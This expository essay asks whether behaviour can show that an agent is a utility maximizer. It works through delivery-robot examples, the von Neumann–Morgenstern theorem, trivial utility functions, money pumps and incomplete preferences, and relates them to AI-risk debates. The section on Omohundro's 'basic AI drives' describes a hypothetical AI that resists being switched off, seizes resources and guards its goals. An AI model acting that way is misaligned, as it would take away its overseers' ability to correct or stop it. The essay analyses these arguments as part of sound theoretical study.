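# Whether behavior can distinguish utility maximizers from other kinds of agent

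## What is a utility maximizer, and why does the idea appear in arguments about AI risk?

In economics and decision theory, a utility maximizer is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number assigned to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and expected utility is the average over an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Economists use the idea to explain why people buy insurance, and political scientists use it to explain why they vote. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems, use it to predict how very capable machines would behave. Several well-known arguments that such machines would be dangerous start from the claim that they would be utility maximizers. But people use the phrase to mean quite different things, and the conclusions about danger depend on which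 meaning they have in mind.

### A delivery robot with two routes

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from a depot to a customer. The main road always takes 20 minutes. The canal path takes 10 minutes if the drawbridge is down and 40 if it is up, which happens on one trip in five.

A state describes the world at one moment. For a delivery robot, it includes where the robot is, whether the parcel is aboard, and whether the bridge is up. A history, or trajectory, is the whole sequence of states and actions over time. In one history, the robot leaves the depot, turns onto the canal path, finds the bridge up, waits, crosses, and hands over the parcel. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action after every possible history. One policy might include "take the canal path, and wait if the bridge is up." Another might include "take the canal path unless the bridge was up on both of the last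 two trips," which the robot can follow only if it keeps some record of the past.

Now give the outcomes numbers: 10 for delivery in 10 minutes, 7 for delivery in 20 and 0 for delivery in 40. The robot cannot simply pick the best outcome, because it does not know where the bridge will be. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the usual recipe. The agent assigns a value to each outcome and a probability to each outcome given each action, and then takes the action with the highest average. In symbols, the expected utility of an action a is

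EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent does a, and u(o) is its utility. For the canal path this comes to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. For the road it is 7, so the robot takes the canal path. If the bridge were up on two trips in five, the canal path would be worth only 6 and the robot would take the road. The switch comes at 30%.

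An outcome may be a state or a whole history. Suppose the bridge comes down after a short wait, so that the robot reaches the door at the same time and with the same battery charge whether it takes the canal path or the road. The final state is then the same, so a utility function over final states must give both trips the same number. A utility function over histories can still rank one trip above the other, perhaps because the robot's owner dislikes having it on the canal path.

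AI researchers usually describe such problems as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a numerical reward for each step. Most versions add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The task is to find a policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. If the robot receives −1 for every minute before delivery, with no discounting, the canal path scores −16 on average and the road −20. Such a sum is a restricted kind of utility function over histories. Because it adds up a separate number for each step, it can't represent a preference for one particular sequence as a whole. With finitely many states and actions and a discount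 factor below 1, some policy that depends only on the present state does as well as any policy that uses the full history.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

So far the utilities have come from nowhere. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive them from preferences. Their theorem deals with lotteries, meaning options that give each of several outcomes a definite probability. The canal path is a lottery with an 80% chance of a 10-minute delivery and a 20% chance of a 40-minute one. They placed four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences among lotteries:

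- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. This excludes an outcome so terrible that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for an ordinary gain.
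- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A (and otherwise C) to the same chance of B (and otherwise C), whatever C may be.

An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another whenever the first has the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so doubling every utility or adding five to each doesn't change the agent's choices.

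The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how to measure a utility function. One assigns 0 to the worst outcome and 10 to the best, then finds the lottery between them that the agent considers exactly as good as the middle outcome. If the robot is indifferent between a certain 20-minute delivery and a lottery with a 70% chance of a 10-minute delivery and a 30% chance of a 40-minute one, the 20-minute delivery has a utility of 7. This number summarizes the robot's preferences and need not be stored in its memory.

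The axioms do exclude some patterns of choice, once the outcomes are fixed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, uses a version of the Allais paradox in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Offered a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. Offered a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, most take the 45% chance of $5 million. The second pair halves every chance of winning in the first, so independence requires the same choice both times. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that the utility of $1 million is more than 0.9 times that of $5 million, and the second implies that it is less, so no utility function over sums of money fits both.

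Completeness seems demanding as a condition on a person's judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether a rational person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. But if "prefers" means only "chooses", the person's behavior satisfies completeness automatically, because they will end up choosing something.

The theorem takes the set of outcomes as given, and for arguments about AI this matters more than any single axiom. *VNM Theorem*, a summary by the LessWrong contributor abramdemski, starts with "some set of outcomes" and builds the gambles from those. The axioms don't settle whether an outcome is the parcel's arrival time, the state of the whole city at midnight or every turn of the robot's wheels. The philosopher Johanna Thoma shows why this matters in the handbook chapter *Decision Theory*. An agent that prefers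 b to a, c to b, and a to c violates transitivity. But if an analyst splits a into two outcomes, "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c", the agent ranks the first below b and the second above c, and the violation disappears. If an analyst may always do this, transitivity puts no real limit on what an agent does. Several authors have concluded that the axioms need a further principle, and Thoma cites John Broome's principle that some outcomes differ so trivially that preferring one to the other would be irrational. That may be a reasonable requirement for people, but it is an addition to the theorem, and anyone who applies the theorem to a machine has to supply a list of outcomes.

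### Computing utility, acting as if, and having a goal

Three claims about a system are easy to confuse: that it computes and maximizes a utility function, that it behaves as if it did, and that it has a goal.

Suppose one robot stores the utilities 10, 7 and 0, looks up the chance that the bridge is up, calculates the expected utility of each route and takes the better one. This robot is an explicit utility maximizer. A second robot runs one line of code, written by an engineer, that selects the canal path if that chance is below 30% and the road otherwise. It stores no utilities, yet it picks a best route every time. It is an as-if maximizer, meaning that its behavior matches the maximization of some utility function, whatever happens inside it. Decision theorists have long allowed for both. As Thoma puts the traditional requirement, agents should maximize expected utility or act as if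 they did, and people who calculate badly may do better with a simple rule of thumb.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* illustrates the gap between an agent's behavior and its reasoning with the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Setting aside options too large for his remaining budget, his spending must look as though he had put one consistent price on a life, since otherwise he could save more people by moving money around. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, with nothing on offer in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 both fit his behavior. He may also have no price in mind. He may think it indecent to name one, and shuffle the budget until he cannot see how to save anyone else.

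Philosophers disagree about how much one can infer from a successful fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* discusses a related theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. Critics point out that the derived numbers need not match the agent's actual beliefs and desires. The entry replies that such a match is still the best explanation of the pattern in the preferences. That is plausible for a person, about whom we already know a good deal, but less obviously so for the robot with one line of code.

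Having a goal is a separate matter. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2021) describes a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. A natural test is to change the circumstances, for example by closing the road, moving the customer to another street, or dropping a tree across the canal path. A goal-directed delivery robot still delivers the parcel, or at least keeps trying sensible ways to do so. The robot with one line of code drives into the tree, even though it chose its route faultlessly on ordinary days.

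An agent can also have one of these properties without another. Most people who choose as in the Allais paradox pursue goals well, even though no utility function over money fits their choices. A robot that only twitched in the depot yard would pursue nothing, but one could still call it an as-if maximizer by making up a trivial utility function afterwards that rewards exactly those twitches.

### The argument about advanced AI

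The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early and influential version of the argument that utility maximization leads to danger. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes a number of "drives", meaning tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the paper, explains the reasoning using the example of a chess-playing robot.

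Omohundro starts with a system that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether engineers build it from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. Once powerful enough, it can change its own software. The effects of a change can last for the rest of its existence, so it has strong reason to improve its algorithms, and also to work out exactly what its goals are so that it doesn't change them carelessly. He then uses a version of the expected utility theorem, on which an agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility or else be open to exploitation, meaning that it can lose resources with no benefit by its own standards. Under market competition and natural selection, an agent suffers only from the weaknesses that a competitor already exploits. A machine that inspects its own design can look for all its weaknesses, and will remove those that don't take too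 many resources to fix. At the limit, it behaves as a rational economic agent, with a utility function that it represents explicitly and guards against change.

A chess robot can't play chess once someone switches it off, so it will resist being switched off. Space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, so it will try to get more of them, and it has no particular reason to care whom it hurts in the process. Many different goals favor the same means, which later writers call instrumental convergence. Omohundro admits a few odd exceptions to the rule that an agent will protect its utility function. For example, an agent in a conflict might gain by adding a desire for revenge to its utility function and letting its opponent see the change.

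Yudkowsky's essay gives reasons to expect coherence, which means preferences or choices that fit the maximization of one expected utility function over a stated set of outcomes. He describes a large family of theorems as implying that an agent that cannot be seen as maximizing expected utility must be throwing away something it wants. He concludes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but that if a machine is much more capable than people are, they will not be able to spot its remaining mistakes, and it will look to them like an expected utility maximizer. He also notes that the theorems do not settle what an agent should value.

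Grace reconstructs the resulting argument as follows, without endorsing it:

1. Whatever an agent cares about, it does best to give those things consistent numerical values and maximize the expected total. Otherwise it will, in at least some situations, do worse by its own standards.
2. Advanced AI will tend to avoid options that are predictably worse by its own standards, because its makers, its own efforts and the pressure of selection will all have made it good at choosing.
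3. So advanced AI will, roughly, maximize expected utility.
4. Maximizing expected utility is more or less the same as pursuing goals.
5. Highly intelligent systems that pursue goals are dangerous. They will probably be better at getting what they aim for than people are, so any mismatch between their goals and human ones is a serious risk.

One can doubt how far some of this holds. The word "roughly" in step 3 allows for a machine that stops fixing its inconsistencies once the effort is no longer worthwhile, and nobody knows how early that happens. Step 5 depends on a mismatch as well as competence.

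Steps 1 to 3 establish at most an as-if maximizer, an agent that can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out a shorter version of the argument that stops there, in order to attack it, in *There are no coherence theorems*. Step 4 introduces goals, and neither of the older texts proves it. Omohundro did not need to, since his chess robot has a goal from the first sentence. Yudkowsky's examples also involve people who already want something recognizable, such as saved lives or a particular pizza, and he asks only whether they pursue it consistently. For a system whose wants are unknown, step 4 needs its own argument.

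The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to him, summarizes his argument in two premises: any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed. It follows that a system can maximize a utility function without pursuing any goal. The reply calls this argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts also accepts the logical point, and Grace's own defense of the older argument concerns what is likely, not what is logically necessary. Shah's argument depends on the first premise, which sounds too strong to be true.

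## Can any behavior be described as maximizing some utility function?

For any policy, one can write down a utility function that the policy maximizes, as long as utility may depend on whole histories, including the agent's own actions. The proof takes a few lines. Most of the debate has been about how much the existence of such a function matters.

### The construction

Take any deterministic policy π, meaning one that gives a single action after every history, and define

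u(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent earns a point whenever it does what π would do. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give this function for an agent that acts forever and discounts later points by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The total utility of a history is then

U = u(h₁, a₁) + γu(h₂, a₂) + γ²u(h₃, a₃) + …,

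where a₁ is the first action, h₁ is the history before it, and so on.

Each step adds at most one discounted point, so no history scores above 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). An agent that follows π earns the point at every step, whatever the environment does, so it is certain to reach this maximum, and π is optimal. Any policy with some chance of departing from π has a lower expected utility. With γ = 0.9, for example, the maximum is 10, and a policy that departs from π only at the third step scores 10 − 0.81 = 9.19. So π is the only optimal policy, except that other optimal policies may differ from it after histories that can't happen.

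Suppose the delivery robot takes the canal path unless the bridge was up on both of its last two trips, in which case it takes the road. The utility function assigns 1 to the road and 0 to the canal path after two such trips, and the reverse at all other times. It doesn't depend on parcels, minutes, or the probability that the bridge is up, which the proof never uses.

Everitt and colleagues needed the function only for a side point. They were studying agents that can rewrite their own policies or utility functions, and wanted to show that any change to the policy can also come about through a change to the utility function. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, made the function central to an argument about AI risk. He disputed the claim that we can infer that an agent is goal-directed just from knowing that it is intelligent. He left for another essay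 the separate claim that people are particularly likely to build goal-directed agents.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes training one model to learn what a user wants and using its output as the reward for a second system. To show that a suitable reward exists, the paper uses a construction similar to the first. It lets H be the set of histories in which the second system behaves as intended, with no harmful side effects, no resistance to its off switch and so on. If H isn't empty, such behavior is optimal under a reward that the system receives every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. The paper adds that a real reward model might be unable to represent this function, or to learn it from a reasonable amount of data. The proof also doesn't show how to find H, just as the first construction doesn't show how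 to find π.

### Twitching robots and short lives

Shah gives the example of a robot that constantly twitches. Its policy is to twitch after every history, so its trivial utility function gives 1 for a twitch and 0 for anything else. An agent that prints the letter A whatever anyone types has the same kind of function. Both maximize expected utility perfectly, but they are not goal-directed in Grace's sense, since neither works to make any outcome more likely when circumstances change. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends the point to every object in the universe, because each one perfectly maximizes the function that assigns 1 to the actual effects of its behavior and 0 to any other effects it might have had.

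A twitching robot could be dangerous if it were an explicit utility maximizer whose utility was its lifetime number of twitches. It would then have reason to avoid breaking down, and so to collect spare parts and guard its power supply. But a motor on a timer does none of this. It stops when it wears out, so a utility function that fits its behavior has to make stopping at that moment at least as good as anything else it could have done.

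The summed function above doesn't always make π optimal. Suppose a robot that follows π runs out of battery after two steps. If it plugs itself in at the first step, which π would not do, it lasts for ten steps and can follow π for the other nine. Without discounting, following π throughout earns 1 + 1 = 2, while plugging in first earns 0 + 9 = 9, so π is not optimal for the utility function built to fit it. The proof fails here because it assumes that the agent's actions don't affect the number of steps. Everitt and colleagues can assume this because their histories never end.

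The usual fix is to assign utility to the history as a whole: 1 if every action in it is the one π would have taken, and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of any policy is then the probability that it matches π throughout. For π this probability is 1, so no policy can do better, however long a robot that deviates might live. The reward that Leike and colleagues describe has the same effect, because it is 0 from the point where the history leaves H.

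Other repairs keep the sum. One gives 0 for each step that complies and −1 for each that doesn't, so extra steps can never add to the total. Another sets the discount factor γ below one half, so that complying now is worth more than complying at every later step combined.

| Utility function | Robot complies and lasts 2 steps | Robot plugs itself in and lasts 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each complying step, added up | 2 | 9 |
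| 1 if the whole history complies, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 for each complying step, −1 for each deviation, added up | 0 | −1 |
| 1 for each complying step, with γ = 1/3 | 1.33 | 0.50 |

The first and third functions differ only by one point per step. That has no effect on the ranking when all histories have the same length, but here the lengths vary, and it reverses the ranking.

### Random agents

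Suppose someone rolls dice once for each possible history to choose an action, records the actions in a table, and has a robot follow the table. The robot's behavior will look like nonsense, but its policy is deterministic, so the same construction gives a trivial utility function for which that policy is the only optimal one.

A robot that tosses a coin at each step is harder to describe as a utility maximizer. Suppose it takes the canal path with probability p and the road otherwise, with expected utilities of 8 and 7. Its expected utility is 8p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + p, which is highest at p = 1, so a robot that sometimes takes the road is not maximizing. The same holds for any pair of values, because expected utility is linear in p, and a straight line reaches its maximum at one end unless it is flat. It also holds for whole policies, because a random policy is in effect a lottery over deterministic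 ones. Its expected utility is the weighted average of theirs, which equals the highest of them only when they all tie.

So a random policy is optimal only when the actions it chooses among are tied for best. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) creates such ties by giving a reward of 0 to every action the policy might take and −1 to every other. If a robot takes the canal path 70% of the time, this reward makes its policy optimal, but taking the path 50% of the time, or always, is also optimal. The trivial utility function makes a deterministic policy's behavior the only optimal behavior, but it can only make a random policy's behavior one of several. If that is enough, a simpler choice is to give every history the same utility, which makes every policy optimal in every environment.

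An observer can also choose the utility function after the coins have landed. AI Impacts does this with a utility function that rates the observed history above all others. Such a function fits any record of past behavior, but it doesn't make the coin-tossing policy optimal in advance, because a policy certain to take those same actions would have been more likely to produce that history.

### What follows from the result

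We have to know the policy already to write down the trivial utility function, so we can't use the function to predict anything that we couldn't predict from the policy. Suppose we have watched the delivery robot for 100 trips, and on the next one a tree lies across the canal path. Two trivial functions can fit all 100 trips equally well, with one rewarding turning back and the other rewarding driving into the tree. If we had reason to think that the robot's utility depended only on its arrival time, we would expect it to turn back. That prediction comes from the assumption about what utility depends on, which is not part of the claim that the robot maximizes some utility function.

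The result also leaves open whether a given system has a goal. A chess program that plays to win maximizes a trivial utility function too, one that rewards exactly the moves it makes, but this is no evidence that it isn't trying to win. Maximizing some utility function doesn't show that a system has a goal, either. One objection is that "win at chess" is a far shorter description than a list of every move in every position, and some attempts to measure goal-directedness rely on that difference.

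Not every policy maximizes a utility function of a particular kind, either. For instance, if utility can depend only on states, no utility function fits some patterns of choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes an example in which choices from one starting point imply that state A is better than state B, and choices from another imply the opposite.

Shah considers whether this means the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has no content. Most of its axioms concern lotteries, which his setting lacks because each action leads to a known next state. The remaining requirement is that preferences among outcomes be transitive. If we only ever see an agent choose one history over others, we can meet this requirement trivially by ranking the chosen history higher.

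Critics replied that this setting is too narrow. They said the slogan that all behavior maximizes expected utility is misleading because it relies on an uninteresting notion of outcomes, and because we can often find out what a real system would have done in other circumstances. Shah agreed that the claim has content once we know such counterfactual choices. Suppose a robot is offered delivery slots two at a time, and would pay a little to get noon rather than one o'clock, one o'clock rather than two, and two o'clock rather than noon. If the outcomes are the slots and the money, and the robot prefers to keep its money, no utility function fits these choices, because noon would need a higher utility than itself.

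The condition "if the outcomes are the slots and the money" is essential. A policy covers every possible history, including those that never happen, so in one sense Shah's construction assumed complete counterfactual knowledge from the start. But a history includes everything that came before, so it never occurs twice. An agent that chooses among whole histories never faces the same option again, so its choices can't contradict each other. They can do so only if we count the noon slot in the first offer and the noon slot in the third as the same outcome.

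Shah replied to the critics that the argument he opposed gives us no such information, because it assumes only that a machine is intelligent and nothing about its options or what it would choose among them. This seems right, but it limits the result to abstract arguments. Anyone with an actual system to study can learn something about its options and choices.

### The same problem in philosophy

James Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, raises this difficulty while asking whether decision theory can tell people what it is rational to do. Thoma's example distinguishes outcomes by the alternative on offer, but Dreier points out that the date alone is enough to distinguish them. A woman who seems to choose in a circle makes her choices at different times, so the option she turned down on one occasion is not exactly the option she chose on the next. Her choices therefore can't reveal intransitive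 preferences. Dreier writes that describing outcomes this finely "threatens to trivialize the axioms". He proposes asking her whether she regarded the two options as different. If she didn't, her preferences are inconsistent, but we learn this partly from her answer.

Dreier also thinks it misleading to treat "maximize expected utility" as advice. A person whose preferences violate the axioms has no utility function to maximize, and a person whose preferences satisfy them is already maximizing. He would therefore rather advise people to attend to the axioms. But that advice is useful only if some rule settles which outcomes count as the same. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) argues that decision theory can't settle this, because it assumes that the description of a problem already captures everything that matters to the agent. Broome's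 principle about trivial differences is one attempt to supply such a rule.

Moral philosophers have a parallel debate about "consequentializing". Act-consequentialism is the view that an act is right when no available alternative has a better outcome. Many moral theories are incompatible with this view, such as those on which lying is wrong whatever its consequences. Douglas Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, describes how to turn such a theory into a consequentialist one by ranking outcomes according to whatever features the original theory uses to sort acts into right and wrong. The new theory then requires the same acts as the original.

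The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates this with the view that an act is right if it accords with God's will, and that God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments. The consequentialist counterpart ranks one outcome above another exactly when the agent keeps the commandments in the first and breaks one in the second. This ranking has only two levels, compliance and violation, so it is the trivial utility function with the commandments in place of π. The recipe also requires that an act's outcome cover everything that would be true if the agent performed it, including the fact that the agent performed it, not just what the act causes.

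Some moral judgments don't fit a single ranking of outcomes shared by everyone. Most people think it would be wrong for Abe to break a promise in order to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Yet if broken promises are bad, two are presumably worse than one, so under a shared ranking, Abe should break his. Consequentializers usually respond by letting the ranking vary from person to person. Abe's ranking puts the outcome in which he keeps his own promise at the top because he has a special responsibility for that promise, but a bystander's ranking need not.

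Philosophers disagree about which moral theories the method works for. Portmore argues that it works for any plausible theory, and Dreier has defended a similar thesis, but Campbell Brown argues in *Consequentialize This* that some views have no consequentialist counterpart. Much depends on what one requires of a ranking. If an agent has finitely many options and the ranking has no cycles, at least one option has an outcome that no other beats. A consequentialist counterpart would permit that option, so it can't match a theory with true moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong. A policy never raises this problem, because it always gives some action.

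In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. A. Schroeder thinks that whether we can consequentialize a theory matters less than whether we should. The two versions of the Ten Commandments view reach the same verdict on every act, but for different reasons. On one version, lying is wrong because God forbids it, and on the other, because an outcome that contains the lie ranks lower. The delivery robot that calculated expected utilities and the one that ran a single line of code differed in much the same way.

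### A version that two purchases can refute

Economists also ask whether behavior fits some utility function, but they define the outcomes and options before examining the behavior. In the theory of consumer choice, an outcome is a basket of goods, and the options are the baskets a shopper can afford at the day's prices. Economists also assume that the shopper always prefers more. Without such an assumption, a function that gives every basket the same utility would fit any choices.

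Suppose that on Monday apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a shopper with $5 buys one apple and two pears. On Tuesday apples cost $2 and pears $1, and the shopper, again with $5, buys two apples and one pear. No single utility function fits both purchases, though each looks unremarkable on its own.

- On Monday, Tuesday's basket would have cost $4, and the remaining dollar would have bought a third apple. The shopper passed up three apples and one pear, which is better than two apples and one pear. So Monday's basket has a higher utility than Tuesday's.
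- On Tuesday, Monday's basket would have cost $4, and the remaining dollar would have bought a third pear. The shopper passed up one apple and three pears, which is better than one apple and two pears. So Tuesday's basket has a higher utility than Monday's.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved a theorem that covers any finite number of purchases. A list of purchases forms a cycle if, each time, the shopper could have bought the next basket on the list for no more than they spent, counting the first basket as next after the last. Some utility function on which more is better fits all the purchases if and only if there is no cycle in which buying the next basket instead would ever have left the shopper with money over. In the example, the shopper would have had a dollar left over both times, so no such function fits.

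The theorem also provides a test that a computer can run. Write pₜ for the prices at purchase t and xₜ for the basket, so that pₜ·xₛ is the cost of basket s at the prices of purchase t. The purchases fit a utility function if and only if one can find numbers Uₜ, and positive numbers λₜ, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

Here Uₜ is the utility of basket t, and λₜ is the value of an extra dollar on that day. For the fruit, the two conditions are U₂ ≤ U₁ − λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible when both are positive. When suitable numbers exist, they define a utility function that gives each basket x the smallest value of Uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ) across all purchases t. Any basket the shopper could afford at purchase t then has utility at most Uₜ, and the basket they bought has utility exactly Uₜ.

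Passing the test shows only that the shopper is an as-if maximizer, and sometimes passing is easy. If the shopper had $5 to spend on Monday and $50 on Tuesday, and spent all of it both times, Tuesday's basket would have been unaffordable on Monday whatever it contained. The two purchases could not form a cycle, so they would test nothing. A shopper who fails the test may be inconsistent, or may have stopped liking pears overnight.

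As Dreier described, the contradiction can always be removed by treating a pear on Monday and a pear on Tuesday as different goods, so that some utility function fits both baskets. Redescribing the goods may even be correct. A shopper who wants presents to look expensive cares about the price as well as the fruit, and this shopper bought more of the more expensive fruit on both days. An economist who thinks this is the reason can add price to the description of the goods and predict that the third basket will also contain more of the more expensive fruit. But if the economist waits for each purchase and then redescribes the goods to fit it, no purchase can count against the theory.

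## What do coherence theorems prove?

An analyst who is allowed to redescribe the outcomes can always find a utility function that fits an agent's choices. Writers on AI risk cite coherence theorems to argue that, when the outcomes stay fixed, an agent whose choices fit no utility function risks giving up something it wants and getting nothing in return. Yudkowsky opens *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* by asking why an artificial intelligence would care that a formalism is popular with academics. Avoiding such losses would be a good reason for it to care about the formalism. The argument is strong for an agent with circular preferences but much weaker for one that has no preference either way between some of its options. No theorem shows that the second kind of agent must lose anything.

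### Paying to go around in a circle

Take the robot that prefers a noon delivery slot to one o'clock, one o'clock to two, and two o'clock to noon, and that will pay a cent for each improvement. It holds the noon slot and a dollar. A trader makes three offers:

1. The robot pays a cent to exchange noon for two o'clock, and has 99 cents left.
2. It pays a cent to exchange two o'clock for one o'clock, and has 98 cents left.
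3. It pays a cent to exchange one o'clock for noon, and has 97 cents left.

The robot has the noon slot again but is three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the offers. Philosophers call this a money pump. Accepting all three offers is a dominated strategy, because the robot would have kept the noon slot and the whole dollar if it had refused them.

Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* that a robot that looks ahead can escape this version. Suppose it knows that these three offers are coming and that the trader will leave as soon as it refuses one. It can then use backward induction, which means working out its last choice first. It would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave it with the noon slot and 97 cents. Refusing the second would leave it with two o'clock and 99 cents, which it prefers. It therefore accepts the first offer and refuses the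 second, paying one cent in total for a slot it prefers to its original one.

Gustafsson designs another pump that works even on robots with foresight. The robot again holds the noon slot. The trader first offers to go away for a cent. If the robot refuses, the trader offers to swap one o'clock for noon at no charge, and if it refuses that too, two o'clock for noon. The robot prefers two o'clock to noon, so it knows it would accept the last offer. Refusing one o'clock would therefore leave it with two o'clock, and it prefers one o'clock, so it would accept the middle offer. Refusing to pay the cent would therefore leave it with one o'clock. It prefers noon with a cent less, so it pays, although it could have kept noon for free by refusing all three offers. If small changes in money don't alter its preferences, a longer series of offers can make it pay more than $1 million.

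The robot could decide beforehand to refuse every offer and stick to that plan. But when the last offer came, it would have to keep noon even though it preferred two o'clock. A robot with circular preferences that meets this trader must either pay and gain nothing or act against one of its own preferences.

In a comment on Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems*, Shah turned the basic idea into a short theorem. Suppose that for any two situations x and y, the agent would pay some amount of money, possibly negative, to move from x to y. Suppose also that the agent never loses money overall on a series of moves that returns to its starting point. Then if the agent would pay a positive amount to move from x to y, and from y to z, it must demand money to move from z back to x. Otherwise it would lose money over the three moves.

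The theorem is correct, and it derives a fact about preferences from the absence of losses. But it assumes that the agent has a fixed price for every possible move. It also proves only that preferences aren't circular, and an expected utility maximizer must satisfy much stronger conditions.

### What the famous theorems assume

Thornley examined the theorems that people cite for a stronger claim, that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. He found that none of them proves this claim.

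The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a representation theorem. It proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value represents them. It doesn't involve traders or losses, so it doesn't establish whether an agent that violates an axiom loses anything as a result. Savage's theorem is also a representation theorem.

Dutch book arguments do involve losses. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. They will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and the same for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker can sell them both tickets for $1.20 and pay out $1 whatever the weather, so they are sure to lose 20 cents. Similar arguments apply to people who revise their probabilities in the wrong way when they learn something. But these arguments only restrict what an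 agent believes, so a robot with coherent probabilities for the drawbridge can still have circular preferences among delivery slots.

The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closest to what Thornley's opponents need. Suppose the delivery robot doesn't know how likely the bridge is to be up. As before, the road has a utility of 7, and the canal path has 10 if the bridge is down and 0 if it is up. A third route, along a towpath, has 8 if the bridge is down and 2 if it is up. Tossing a coin between the road and the canal path gives an average of 8.5 with the bridge down and 3.5 with it up, so tossing the coin is better than taking the towpath either way. The towpath is also never the best route, whatever the probability that the bridge is up. It beats the road only if that probability is below 1/6, and the canal path only if it is above 1/2.

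According to the theorem, a policy for choosing actions based on observations avoids domination exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a probability above zero. This connects avoiding waste with maximizing expected utility. But the theorem supplies only the probabilities. It assumes that the agent can rank all the outcomes consistently and that each outcome already has a utility, like the 7, 10, 0, 8 and 2 in the example. The proof treats each policy as a point in space, with its utility in each circumstance as a coordinate, and finds the probabilities by passing a flat surface between the policies the agent could follow and those that would dominate its own. Without a single number for each outcome, these points can't be defined and the proof doesn't work.

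The missing assumption is completeness, the axiom that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley finds that Omohundro also omits it when trying to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities.

### Preferences with gaps

An agent can have incomplete preferences even though it always ends up choosing something. Thornley points out that there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot receives an extra dollar. But someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be undecided when a dollar is added to the egg. In that case, they have a gap in their preferences, which makes those preferences incomplete.

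Thornley also gives a numerical example, in which a woman choosing a career cares about pay and about how much she would love the work. She thinks pay deserves somewhere between 40% and 60% of the weight, and she prefers one job to another only if it comes out ahead across that whole range. Option A is an accounting job with a pay score of 11 and a love score of 0. Option A− is the same job with a pay score of 10. Option B is a job as a musician, with a pay score of 0 and a love score of 10.

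| Option | Total if pay has 60% of the weight | Total if pay has 40% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| A: accountant with the raise | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| A−: accountant without the raise | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| B: musician | 4.0 | 6.0 |

She prefers A to A−, but she has no preference between B and either accounting job. No single utility function over the three jobs represents these preferences. If having no preference means having equal utility, A and A− must both have the same utility as B, and therefore as each other, but she prefers A. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) shows that when completeness is dropped from one standard system of axioms, a set of expected utility functions replaces the single function, much like the range of weights here.

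An observer who saw enough of her choices could detect such a gap. If her choice between A and B varies, and so does her choice between A− and B, but she never takes A− over A, then no single utility function over jobs fits her choices.

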